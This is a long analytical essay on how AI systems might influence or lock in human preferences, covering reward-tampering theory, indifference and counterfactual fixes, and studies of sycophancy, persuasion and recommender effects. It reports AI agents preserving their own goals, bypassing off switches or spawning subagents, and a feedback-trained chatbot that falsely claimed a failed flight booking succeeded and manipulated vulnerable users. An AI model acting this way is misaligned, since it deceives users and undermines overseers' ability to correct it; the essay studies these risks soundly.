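Their general results depend on three assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must be uninformative, which means that it holds no clues about how the world will develop. It must also be state-based, which means that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the settings have become by then. Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward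 function at all if the function is private and state-based.

They derive these claims from a diagram of what causes what. An agent can have a reason to influence the settings only if a causal chain runs from its action, through the settings, to a reward it counts. A TI-considering agent has such a chain, because its action affects the next settings, which determine its next action, which affects a later state that the agent scores by its present settings. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though the next settings won't affect its next action, which breaks the chain.

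So the naive planner, which did worst by Anna's present values, is the one that a user can correct. We clearly want this in the grid, where the initial settings are a mistake and the user knows better. But neither of Anna's preferences is a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

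TI-ignoring agents are also easy to exploit. To turn a TI-ignoring book-lover into a book-burner, the arsonist only has to offer it one extra book. The agent plans as if it will go on collecting books whatever happens to its settings, so it counts the offer as a free book, accepts, and then starts burning its collection. This is consistent with Claim 3, which implies that the agent gains nothing from the change of goal itself. The agent doesn't expect to lose anything by the change either, so a tiny bribe is enough.

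### Why human preferences break the assumptions

The assumptions are plausible for a reward function stored in a computer, but much less so for human preferences. One reason is that people act on their preferences. Suppose Anna can hire a demolition crew herself tomorrow. A TI-ignoring AI disregards changes in its own goal, but it still has to predict what Anna will do, just as it would predict the weather. It foresees that she will replace the library, which scores −1 by today's values. If it could keep her fond of the library by spending 1 point on persuasion today, it would score 9 instead. Claim 3 therefore doesn't protect Anna, because her preferences affect the building directly.

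Claim 2 is more worrying for a TI-considering AI. If its goal depends on what living people want, it can preserve its current goal either by rewriting its program or by keeping those people as they are. An AI that couldn't rewrite itself would have a reason to stop Anna from changing her mind, and perhaps to prevent the birth of anyone who might disagree with her. Preventing an AI from modifying itself could therefore make it more dangerous to the people it serves.

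Human preferences aren't state-based either. As Voorhoeve observed, people care about which preferences they have. An addict may want to stop wanting the drug, and a religious man may want to keep his faith until he dies. World-histories include what goes on in people's minds, so someone's present ranking of histories can favour those in which he later wants certain things. An AI that follows this ranking has a direct reason to influence what he will want. The addict may be grateful for this, but if the religious man begins to doubt at sixty, he might find the AI arguing against him to satisfy the preferences he had at thirty.

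Preferences also carry information. If Anna turns against the library, it may be because the roof is leaking. Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-considering agent might alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and treat them as a guide to what can go wrong in a particular case.

They also discuss agents that treat the right reward function as something to discover. One version, which they call direct learning, uses what the user says and does as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid, it goes straight to the user to learn about diamonds if it knows the user is trustworthy. Another follows the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Neither can gain by steering the user toward wishes that are easier to satisfy, but either might press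 the user too hard for information, even interrogating them forcefully.

However, direct learning assumes there is one fixed preference to learn. If Anna really changes her mind, what she says today and tomorrow is evidence about two different preferences, and more evidence won't determine which one the AI should satisfy. The other version can exclude changes of mind that the AI caused. But if Anna would have changed her mind anyway, the AI's designers still have to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

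### Should one date decide for all the others?

Since an AI following U′ would probably end up with U″, the programmers might as well give it U″ from the start, if they can accept the result. Some of the people who replied to Wei Dai could accept it, including wedrifid, who pointed out that many living people have altruistic preferences that could take future agents into account. He also thought U″ was at least coherent enough to implement without a catastrophic or absurd result.

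Another commenter, jimmy, wanted the AI to maximize only his own utility, which would include other people's preferences to the extent that he cared about them. He saw giving others any more weight than that as just cooperation, which he considered great because it makes the project more likely to succeed. He therefore thought the right group to average over was everyone the designers could easily trade with, and that living people were the easiest to trade with.

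These arguments for U″ aren't utilitarian. Somebody born in 2050 has little to offer the designers of 2030, so jimmy's argument gives them little reason to include that person for his own sake. And wedrifid didn't claim to be a utilitarian. He said his moral philosophy was that the universe should be made to maximize his utility, and somebody asked why he shouldn't put another person's name there instead. Being himself didn't seem a good enough reason. We can ask the same question about dates, since the people of 2030 are set apart only by being alive when someone switched the AI on.

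This is why Wei Dai doubted that anyone who was already a utilitarian would subscribe to U″. Utilitarians count a preference equally no matter whose it is, and a date of birth seems a poor reason for an exception. Under a rule fixed in 2030, Teo, who is born in 2050, gets only what Rosa and Ines wished for people like him. He may do very well if they were generous, but wedrifid's reply makes his prospects depend on that generosity. If they cared about him only a little, nothing he or anyone else wants later will change the AI's goal.

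A better argument for fixing the date is that preferences may otherwise drift towards something terrible. LauraABJ, who had raised the case of the heroin addict, feared that after a few rounds of "maximizing changing utilities" everyone would end up wireheaded, living on direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. But she also thought that if the AI served only the preferences of unaltered humans living today, people would have no room to grow and change. She saw no easy solution, and the dilemma seems real, because a rule that stops people from drifting into addiction also ignores what they come to want for good reasons.

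Economists have faced a similar choice when people's preferences are inconsistent over time, and they commonly judge welfare by the preferences of the earliest self. Caliendo and Findley partly defend this practice. They find that the earliest self's plan may leave all the selves better off than if each pursued its own plan, once the number of decision points passes a threshold, which can be as low as three. This is a good reason to bind people whose successive selves all lose from the conflict between them. But it doesn't apply to Anna, because binding the AI to today's values leaves her later self 8 points worse off.

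Strotz doubted that there was a correct date. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", so weighing one self against another raises the same difficulties as weighing one person against another. In practice, he would have let people bind themselves if the restriction began a couple of years later, because he trusted them to compare distant dates with each other but not with the present. This delay would deal with impatience but not with a change of taste, since the people of 2030 would still be choosing the buildings of 2070.

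He also asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and compared this to whether a nation should be free to vote itself into a dictatorship. Common-law courts, he noted, have typically refused to enforce many such contracts. An AI that replaced U′ with U″ on its own initiative would bind people without a vote, and most of them might not be born yet.

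## A proposed repair: ignore the AI's effect on preferences

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a "simple hack" meant to let an AI follow people's preferences as they change without giving it a reason to change them. Every decision the AI makes affects human utility in two ways, by changing the world and by changing the utility functions people use to judge it. Armstrong's hack was to have the AI decide only by the first effect, measured with the utility functions people have at that moment. He also added a large penalty for deaths, which is a separate repair with its own problems.

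In symbols, let $w$ be the history in which the AI does nothing and $w'$ the history in which it acts. Let $u_{now}$ be a person's utility function before the act and $u_{new}$ the one she has afterwards. Then

$$u_{new}(w') - u_{now}(w) = [u_{now}(w') - u_{now}(w)] + [u_{new}(w') - u_{now}(w')]$$

The left side is the full change in her number. The first bracket is the change in the world as she measures it now, and the second is the change in how she measures it. Armstrong's AI counts only the first bracket.

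Suppose a woman lives in a remote valley and rates the history in which the AI does nothing at 4. The AI could persuade her to like the valley as it is, or it could build the railway she wants. She knows trains are noisy and doesn't mind, but after a year of living beside the line she would value quiet far more than she does today.

| What the AI does | $u_{now}(w')$ | $u_{new}(w')$ | Full change | First bracket |
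|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades her, altering no other facts | 4 | 9 | +5 | 0 |
| Builds the railway | 8 | 1 | −3 | +4 |

An AI that counts the full change persuades her and doesn't build the railway. Armstrong's AI gains nothing by persuading her, and loses if she would mind being persuaded. But it builds the railway because the project is worth +4 by her present values, and this leaves her at 1 by her new values.

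We could also have split the total the other way, by measuring the change in the world with her new utility function:

$$[u_{new}(w') - u_{new}(w)] + [u_{new}(w) - u_{now}(w)]$$

Counting only the first of these brackets also gives 0 for persuasion, since the world is the same before and after. It would also stop the railway if the woman who has come to love quiet would rate the valley without a railway above 1. However, it would reward an AI for acting like Parfit's drug dealer. An addict might rate a history with a daily dose at 10 and one without at 0, so addicting someone and then supplying the drug would score +10. Armstrong's choice of the present utility function avoids this, as long as the person doesn't already want to be an addict.

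Summed over everyone alive, Armstrong's rule is the current-preference rule, U′. The number $u_{now}(w)$ is the same whatever the AI does, so maximizing the first bracket means maximizing $u_{now}(w')$. In his example, an AI uses a tribe's current utility functions to decide whether to industrialise the tribe. If it goes ahead, it bases its later decisions on the utility functions the tribe has after industrialisation.

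### Incentives and side effects

The railway and the factories change what people want, but the AI doesn't build them for that reason. Under Armstrong's rule, an AI earns no points for making people easier to please, which removes a direct incentive to influence them. The rule doesn't remove side effects, which are changes the AI causes while pursuing another goal.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define incentives for influence more broadly. On their definition, a goal creates such an incentive whenever every optimal way of pursuing it makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. It isn't trying to affect anyone, but if its random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, its goal counts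 as creating an incentive. Their definition is a better guide to what will happen to the people around an AI, though the narrower one better describes what the AI is trying to do.

The commenter arbimote thought the AI often couldn't deal with side effects by asking people first. He wrote that satisfying a person's utility function may unavoidably change it, in ways too complex for the person to foresee or for the AI to explain. A tribe that would hate to become industrial can already give that history a low utility, and it can say whether it wants metal tools and medicine. But it may have no opinion about the desires of people who grow up in a factory town, because it has never met anyone like them. The AI would have to act on a guess about what the tribe would think if it understood those desires, rather than on an opinion anyone has held.

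The case of Derek, the reluctant poet, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, is harder because better information might not help. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if this wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will find he is averse to being one.

In their model, the assistant chooses at every step between encouraging Derek and leaving him alone. An assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences makes him a poet and then endlessly encourages him to remain one. Each step of this life is worth −10 by his new preferences, so twenty steps add up to −200. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct cases in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

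Armstrong's AI would do somewhat better, because it would consult Derek's new preferences at its next decision and might let him stop. But it would still have made him a poet, and if giving up poetry revived his ambition, it would start encouraging him again. The initial encouragement is much easier to defend than keeping him at it for forty years, because Derek wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and a good friend might have encouraged him too.

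Scoring by present preferences doesn't remove every direct incentive to influence preferences either, because people act on what they want. We saw this with Anna, who could hire a demolition crew once she had turned against the library. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example based on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. A person plays with a robot and at first cares only about the score and delivering finished soups. In the model, doing a task makes her like it more, so carrying a single onion to a pot moves her preference halfway towards carrying onions. She would then spend more time on onions, which satisfies her initial preferences less well. A robot that follows those initial preferences therefore has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when carrying one would raise the team's score.

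### Many small steps, or one fixed goal

LauraABJ feared that everyone would end up wireheaded. She wrote that heroin doesn't come close to what will be possible after advanced AI, yet some normal people let it change their preferences to the point of death. She agreed that most people, as they are now, wouldn't want to try anything like that. But she thought that if their preferences kept changing, they would probably slide towards wireheading in the end, because it's easy.

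For example, suppose the AI can move Armstrong's tribe only one row down the table at a time, and that each way of life gives people new preferences. Only their final way of life counts.

| Way of life | As foragers rate it | As farmers rate it | As factory workers rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Farming | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Factory work | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Permanent pleasure machines | 0 | 1 | 6 |

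A naive AI takes all three steps. Each step gains a point according to the preferences people have at the time. The tribe ends up in the pleasure machines, which the foragers rate at 0 and the farmers at 1.

A foresighted AI doesn't build factories for the farmers, because it predicts that factory workers would want the machines, an outcome the farmers would hate. So under Armstrong's rule, whether the drift LauraABJ worried about happens depends on how far ahead the AI predicts.

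But in reply to Armstrong, Justin Shovelain objected that an AI that looks ahead might immediately change itself to care only about the utility functions people have now. This change scores very well by those utility functions and has little tendency to alter them. The hack works by ignoring changes in people's preferences, so it can't discourage a change that the AI makes only to itself.

The tribe example shows why the AI would fix its goal straight away. Once it can do so, the AI that serves the farmers no longer has to give up the factories. It can build them, for 6 points, and fix its goal so that it never builds the machines. But the foragers rate factory work at 2, so the AI that serves them prevents this by fixing its own goal before anyone has planted a field. It then introduces farming and stops, so the farmers never get the factories they want.

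Wei Dai's argument about U′ applies here too, because the two rules are nearly the same. A fixed goal isn't always worse than drift, since here it keeps the tribe out of the pleasure machines. But Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie and then optimizes them. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Relearning his preferences periodically wouldn't necessarily help, because if the chatbot has kept him the same, he may ask to stay that way.

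Armstrong soon conceded to arbimote that his proposal was simple and well defined but "just doesn't work", or at least not in the naive way he had hoped. He said an earlier version had worked reasonably well for a one-shot oracle, an AI that only answers a single question. Such an AI has no later decisions to bind, so Shovelain's objection doesn't apply to it. When asked whether he would have less confidence in a simple hack next time, Armstrong replied "Slightly". He had been counting on the other commenters to fix this one.

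### Paying the AI to accept a new goal

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collect several ways to make an AI's reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to manipulate that event. Their example is a robot at a concert. At the entrance, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses a point for asking to see a person's ID. A human checks its wristband decisions 1% of the time, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a mistake.

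If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it can expect about 0.5 points per person, compared with 0.99 if it gives one to everybody. So it gives everybody one, in order to have more customers later. The wristbands play the same role as people's preferences do for an AI that would rather have people who are easy to please.

The remedy closest to Armstrong's hack is a corrective reward. Suppose designers want an AI to maximize one reward, $R$, until a certain moment and another, $R'$, after it. At the switch, they give it a one-off payment:

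$$C = V^*(R,h) - V(R',\pi,h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^*(R,h)$ is the most the AI could still expect to earn if the old reward stayed in force, and $V(R',\pi,h)$ is what it will earn under the new reward if it follows its own policy $\pi$. The compensating reward makes up for whatever the AI loses by the switch and takes away whatever it gains. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the AI then acts optimally for $R$ before the switch and for $R'$ after it. The robot at the door stops giving out extra wristbands, since the compensating reward cancels what it would have earned from them, but at the bar it still serves whoever is wearing one.

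We can apply this to Anna, who rates the library at 10 and the stadium at 2 today and will reverse those ratings tomorrow. Replacing one building with the other subtracts 3 points. If the AI builds the stadium today, the best score it can still reach by today's values is 7, by replacing the stadium with the library.

| What the AI does today | What it does tomorrow | Points by tomorrow's values | Payment | Total |
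|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the library | Replaces it with the stadium | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 |
| Builds the stadium | Keeps it | 10 | 7 − 10 = −3 | 7 |
| Builds the library and fixes its goal | Keeps it | No switch | None | 10 |

The AI builds the library today and knocks it down tomorrow, like the naive planner. This is wasteful, but Anna gets an AI that serves her present preferences and doesn't resist when they change. The compensatory reward also answers Shovelain's objection, because the AI no longer gains anything extra by fixing the goal.

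It doesn't leave the AI worse off either, since the total is 10 both ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that this makes the compensation unstable, because an AI that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. If the designers subtract 99% of it, accepting the new goal is worth 10.07 to Anna's AI, while keeping the old one fixed is still worth 10. But this brings back a little of the original fault, because the AI now keeps 1% of whatever it earns under the new preferences. If it could talk Anna into rating the stadium at 20 tomorrow, it would gain another 0.1.

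*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) criticizes a simple form of indifference in the related case of an AI with an off switch. The AI lets people shut it down when avoiding the switch has a small disadvantage for the AI. But nothing guarantees this disadvantage, so the AI may still have a reason to bypass the switch or turn itself into an agent that lacks one. The method also doesn't make the AI build off switches into other agents it creates.

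The timing of compensation is also a problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's setup, the designers know when the switch happens, but human preferences usually change gradually. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post about AIs that discount the future, suggests compensating an AI regularly, or even continuously, as its utility function changes. The post acknowledges that the AI could create subagents to go on serving its current utility function.

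Even perfect compensation would only make the AI indifferent to what Anna will want tomorrow, so it would have no reason to manipulate her preferences or to take care not to change them.

### Learning a standard that the AI cannot steer

Designers can have an AI try to find out what the right goal is, instead of rewarding it for accepting changes to its goal. This is safe only if the AI can't affect the answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show how hard this is to ensure, using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and will accept whatever the parent says. Becoming a banker is easy and will earn the child 10 points if that is the goal, while becoming a doctor will earn only 1 if that is the goal.

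Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asks the mother. The paper calls a learning process like this riggable, because the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. A riggable process can even make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 2 points, whichever career is right. A child maximizing points still asks her, since 10 − 2 is more than 1. But a future banker or a future doctor would have been 2 points better off asking the father.

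A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change which reward function it ends up with on average. Armstrong and colleagues use an example to show that this condition doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its reward. An agent is about to play chess, with its colour decided by a coin toss, and it gets a point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets a point if its opponent's colour wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

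To exclude this too, the process has to be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the right reward function and the agent can only learn what they are. If $\mu$ stands for a possible environment and $h$ for everything the agent has done and seen, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions can change how likely it thinks each environment is, but not which reward function is right in a given environment. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals what both already think. A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* suggested that an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average, while an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. The swap in the chess game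 has no effect on average, but it reverses the reward every time.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, an idea Armstrong and O'Rourke had already applied to the concert robot. The robot goes by whether a customer would have a wristband if it had checked everybody's ID, rather than whether the customer has one now. It doesn't have to check everybody, only to estimate what the check would have shown, and giving out more wristbands doesn't affect that.

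Applied to people, this means the AI follows what someone would have wanted if it had kept to a fixed policy, such as leaving her alone, a rule that Everitt and colleagues also considered. The designers must still choose between Anna's earlier and later preferences, because an AI could learn about either without influencing it. If she changes her mind because of something true that the AI told her, neither standard will take that into account.

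### Cutting preferences out of the causal chain

An AI with an uninfluenceable standard may still have a reason to influence Anna, because she can still hire her demolition crew. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove this reason too. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. Ranking these preferences from better to worse may be wrong, and even if it weren't, we might not trust the designers to do it. So Farquhar and colleagues want a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences, rather than a reward function that produces the right ones.

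They start from a test that Everitt and others had devised earlier. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it could do better or worse than its best policy allows, were it also able to set that thing independently. As with reward functions, this requires a causal path from the agent's action, through that thing, to its score. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish such an incentive from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing the policy it did. Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by scoring actions as if the path through people's preferences didn't exist:

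1. The designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing.
2. The AI predicts how people's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. For each action it could take, the AI predicts what would happen to the rest of the world if preferences still developed as in step 2.
4. It takes the action with the highest score.

If $\bar{a}$ is the default action and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how preferences would develop after it, the AI chooses the action $a$ that maximizes the expected value of $\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$. Its action affects only the first argument. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over people's preferences.

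In Anna's case, an ordinary AI that scores buildings by today's values would give up a point to keep her fond of the library, and so score 9 instead of −1. A path-specific AI expects her to turn against the library if it does nothing, and must assume she will do so whatever it says to her. Persuading her would therefore only lower the library's score from −1 to −2. The AI builds the stadium instead, which scores 2, and doesn't try to change her mind.

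The method doesn't help Derek. He would go on wanting to be a poet if the assistant left him alone, so the method scores the assistant's encouragement as though he will always want this. The assistant therefore encourages him, and he becomes a poet and is averse to being one. When Carroll and colleagues test a rule of this general kind on their model, the assistant also keeps encouraging him. The tribe would have the same problem, because the AI would have to plan factories as if the workers still thought like foragers.

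Step 3 is also difficult to carry out. Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can identify the quantities it requires, except for effects over a single time step. In the tribe's case, for example, nobody can observe a people who have industrialised but whose preferences have developed as if they hadn't. The AI needs a causal model of how preferences form, and has to rely on it where nobody can check it.

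Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their AI may still systematically change people's preferences as a side effect. Whether this is dangerous depends on what they call stability. Something is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. It can still be easy to manipulate, like a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. But they say that proving a system stable is an open problem, and that several earlier methods depended on stability without acknowledging it.

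Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can usually count on stability. They argue that many real domains don't appear to be stable, and cite the simulated recommendation system in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper as an example. They therefore include accidental changes as well as intended ones in their definition of an incentive for influence.

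## Evidence that AI systems change the people they are trained to please

The arguments so far assume that an AI can change what people want, and that doing so sometimes raises its score. Researchers have started to test these assumptions, but they often measure something other than a preference. Suppose Anna wants a library, talks to a chatbot, and afterwards supports the stadium. Her preference may have changed, if she lost interest in books and took up football. But the chatbot may only have convinced her that the library would flood every winter, which would change her factual beliefs and not her ranking of histories.

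Alternatively, Anna's reported satisfaction may change. She may still want the library but say in a survey that she is happier with the town as it is. Or she may give the chatbot a thumbs-up because it called her plan visionary. The chatbot would then have won a rating by flattery and may have changed nothing else about her. An AI that infers what people want from what they support, click or rate can easily confuse these cases, and so can researchers running an experiment.

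### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates the users of a recommender system, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. At each step the system shows a user a list of items and the user picks one. An angle represents each user's preferences, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to that angle. All users start near 130°. The simulation borrows an economic theory in which people gradually adopt more convenient preferences, ones they expect to be able to satisfy. The researchers also made users near certain angles choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged.

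They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes engagement at the next step, with one that maximizes total engagement over the long run. They also trained a penalized version of the long-run recommender. It earns extra points for items that suit users' initial preferences and for items that suit the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Score by users' preferences at the time | Score by their initial preferences | Score by their preferences under random recommendations |
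|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scores highest when judged by the preferences users have at the time, much as an AI following the running total would. It does this by moving their preferences towards a single point, and judged by their initial preferences, its choices have slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moves users' preferences in the same direction, but less far, and only as a side effect, because it doesn't plan ahead.

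The users' preferences clearly change here, because the program stores them as numbers and those numbers are different afterwards. How long the change lasts depends on the rule the researchers wrote for the users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings are like this. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can lead a system to manipulate preferences where doing so is rewarded, but it provides little evidence about how easily real people change.

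The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of the users learned only from past lists and choices, the kind of record a company has. Measured by the users' initial preferences, the recommender scored 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it. However, the user model still relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

### Chatbots that learn to win ratings

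Williams, Carroll and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. Each round of training made replies rated thumbs-up more likely and those rated thumbs-down less likely.

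In one environment, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, which it did within a few rounds. When the researchers made only 2% of the users reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background, for example from a hint that they were gullible. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, this model looked no worse than the original.

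Another environment bears on DanielLC's question about whether it is easier to change people's preferences than the universe. A user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool fails, and the user tends to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admits this. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user was sure about New York in this weather. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and relied on talking users out of the trip instead.

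Safety training didn't help much either, as harmful behaviour remained even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. But the experiment does not show that anybody's preferences changed. The users are language models, and each conversation lasts only one or two exchanges, so no user can be asked later what they prefer. The training rewarded high ratings, and manipulation was one way to get them. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would rate a chatbot this way, which seems likely.

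According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

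A small number of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions and completed the release on 25 April. By that Sunday it was clear something had gone wrong, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

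This is good evidence that a deployed system can win ratings by flattery. OpenAI trained the system partly to please users, but its guidelines discourage sycophancy, so the flattery was unintended. We can't tell whether a few days of flattery changed what any user wanted, because OpenAI's account includes no measurements of lasting changes in users.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated the AI's responses more highly and were more willing to use it again. Beliefs and intentions can change in this way without a change in values. Someone who cares about being fair to a friend can care just as much after a chatbot has convinced him that the friend was at fault.

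User ratings are a poor guide to such changes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI had a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. The share was substantially lower than average where the AI had distorted people's value judgments or actions. This is only weak evidence that people object to having their values changed, because the signs of such a distortion often included expressions of regret. The method therefore mostly detects changes that people wish had not happened. A user who fully embraced his new values would not regret the change and might well give a thumbs-up.

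### Persuasion, and how much of it lasts

The best evidence of how strongly an AI can influence real people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Many of the persuaders could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

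The AI models were more persuasive than every group, moving opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. Their advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had been practising against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

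In a further experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. They had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a longer period than earlier follow-ups of this kind, which stopped at one or two months.

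The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so their results show what an AI can do when asked to, rather than what it tends to do when trained to please. The persuasion also probably worked mostly by changing beliefs. Someone who wants less crime and hears a dozen claims that a policy would reduce it may support the policy without wanting anything new. The same is true of the donations, since the AI's main strategy was to explain what a gift achieves.

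In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment they ran on the social network X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned American users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It didn't measurably change their party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party.

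Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, probably because they had followed conservative activists while it was on and kept seeing those activists' posts in the chronological feed. This suggests that the effect persists, but Gauthier and colleagues infer this from the accounts people follow and the difference between the two groups, not from a later survey. People had also chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways.

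Views about Trump or the war in Ukraine depend heavily on beliefs, but a change in which issues people put first looks more like a change of preference. Even so, people who see many posts about crime may give it higher priority just because they think there is more of it. The study doesn't establish whether anyone intended the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which would fit an algorithm that picks engaging posts and changes opinions as a side effect. By contrast, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new ways of ordering posts on 9,386 social media users, and four of the five were designed to reduce political polarization.

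Clicks are even harder to interpret than survey answers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign, run on a platform to promote social good, that left people more engaged with the platform long afterwards. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from how users behaved during the campaign and then showed them different things. If someone watches more cooking videos this year than last, he may have come to like them more, or the system may have got better at finding the ones he always liked.

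### Wanting an AI's company

Experiments on emotional support come closer to measuring what people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, for instance by claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in the user, while others were cold and formal.

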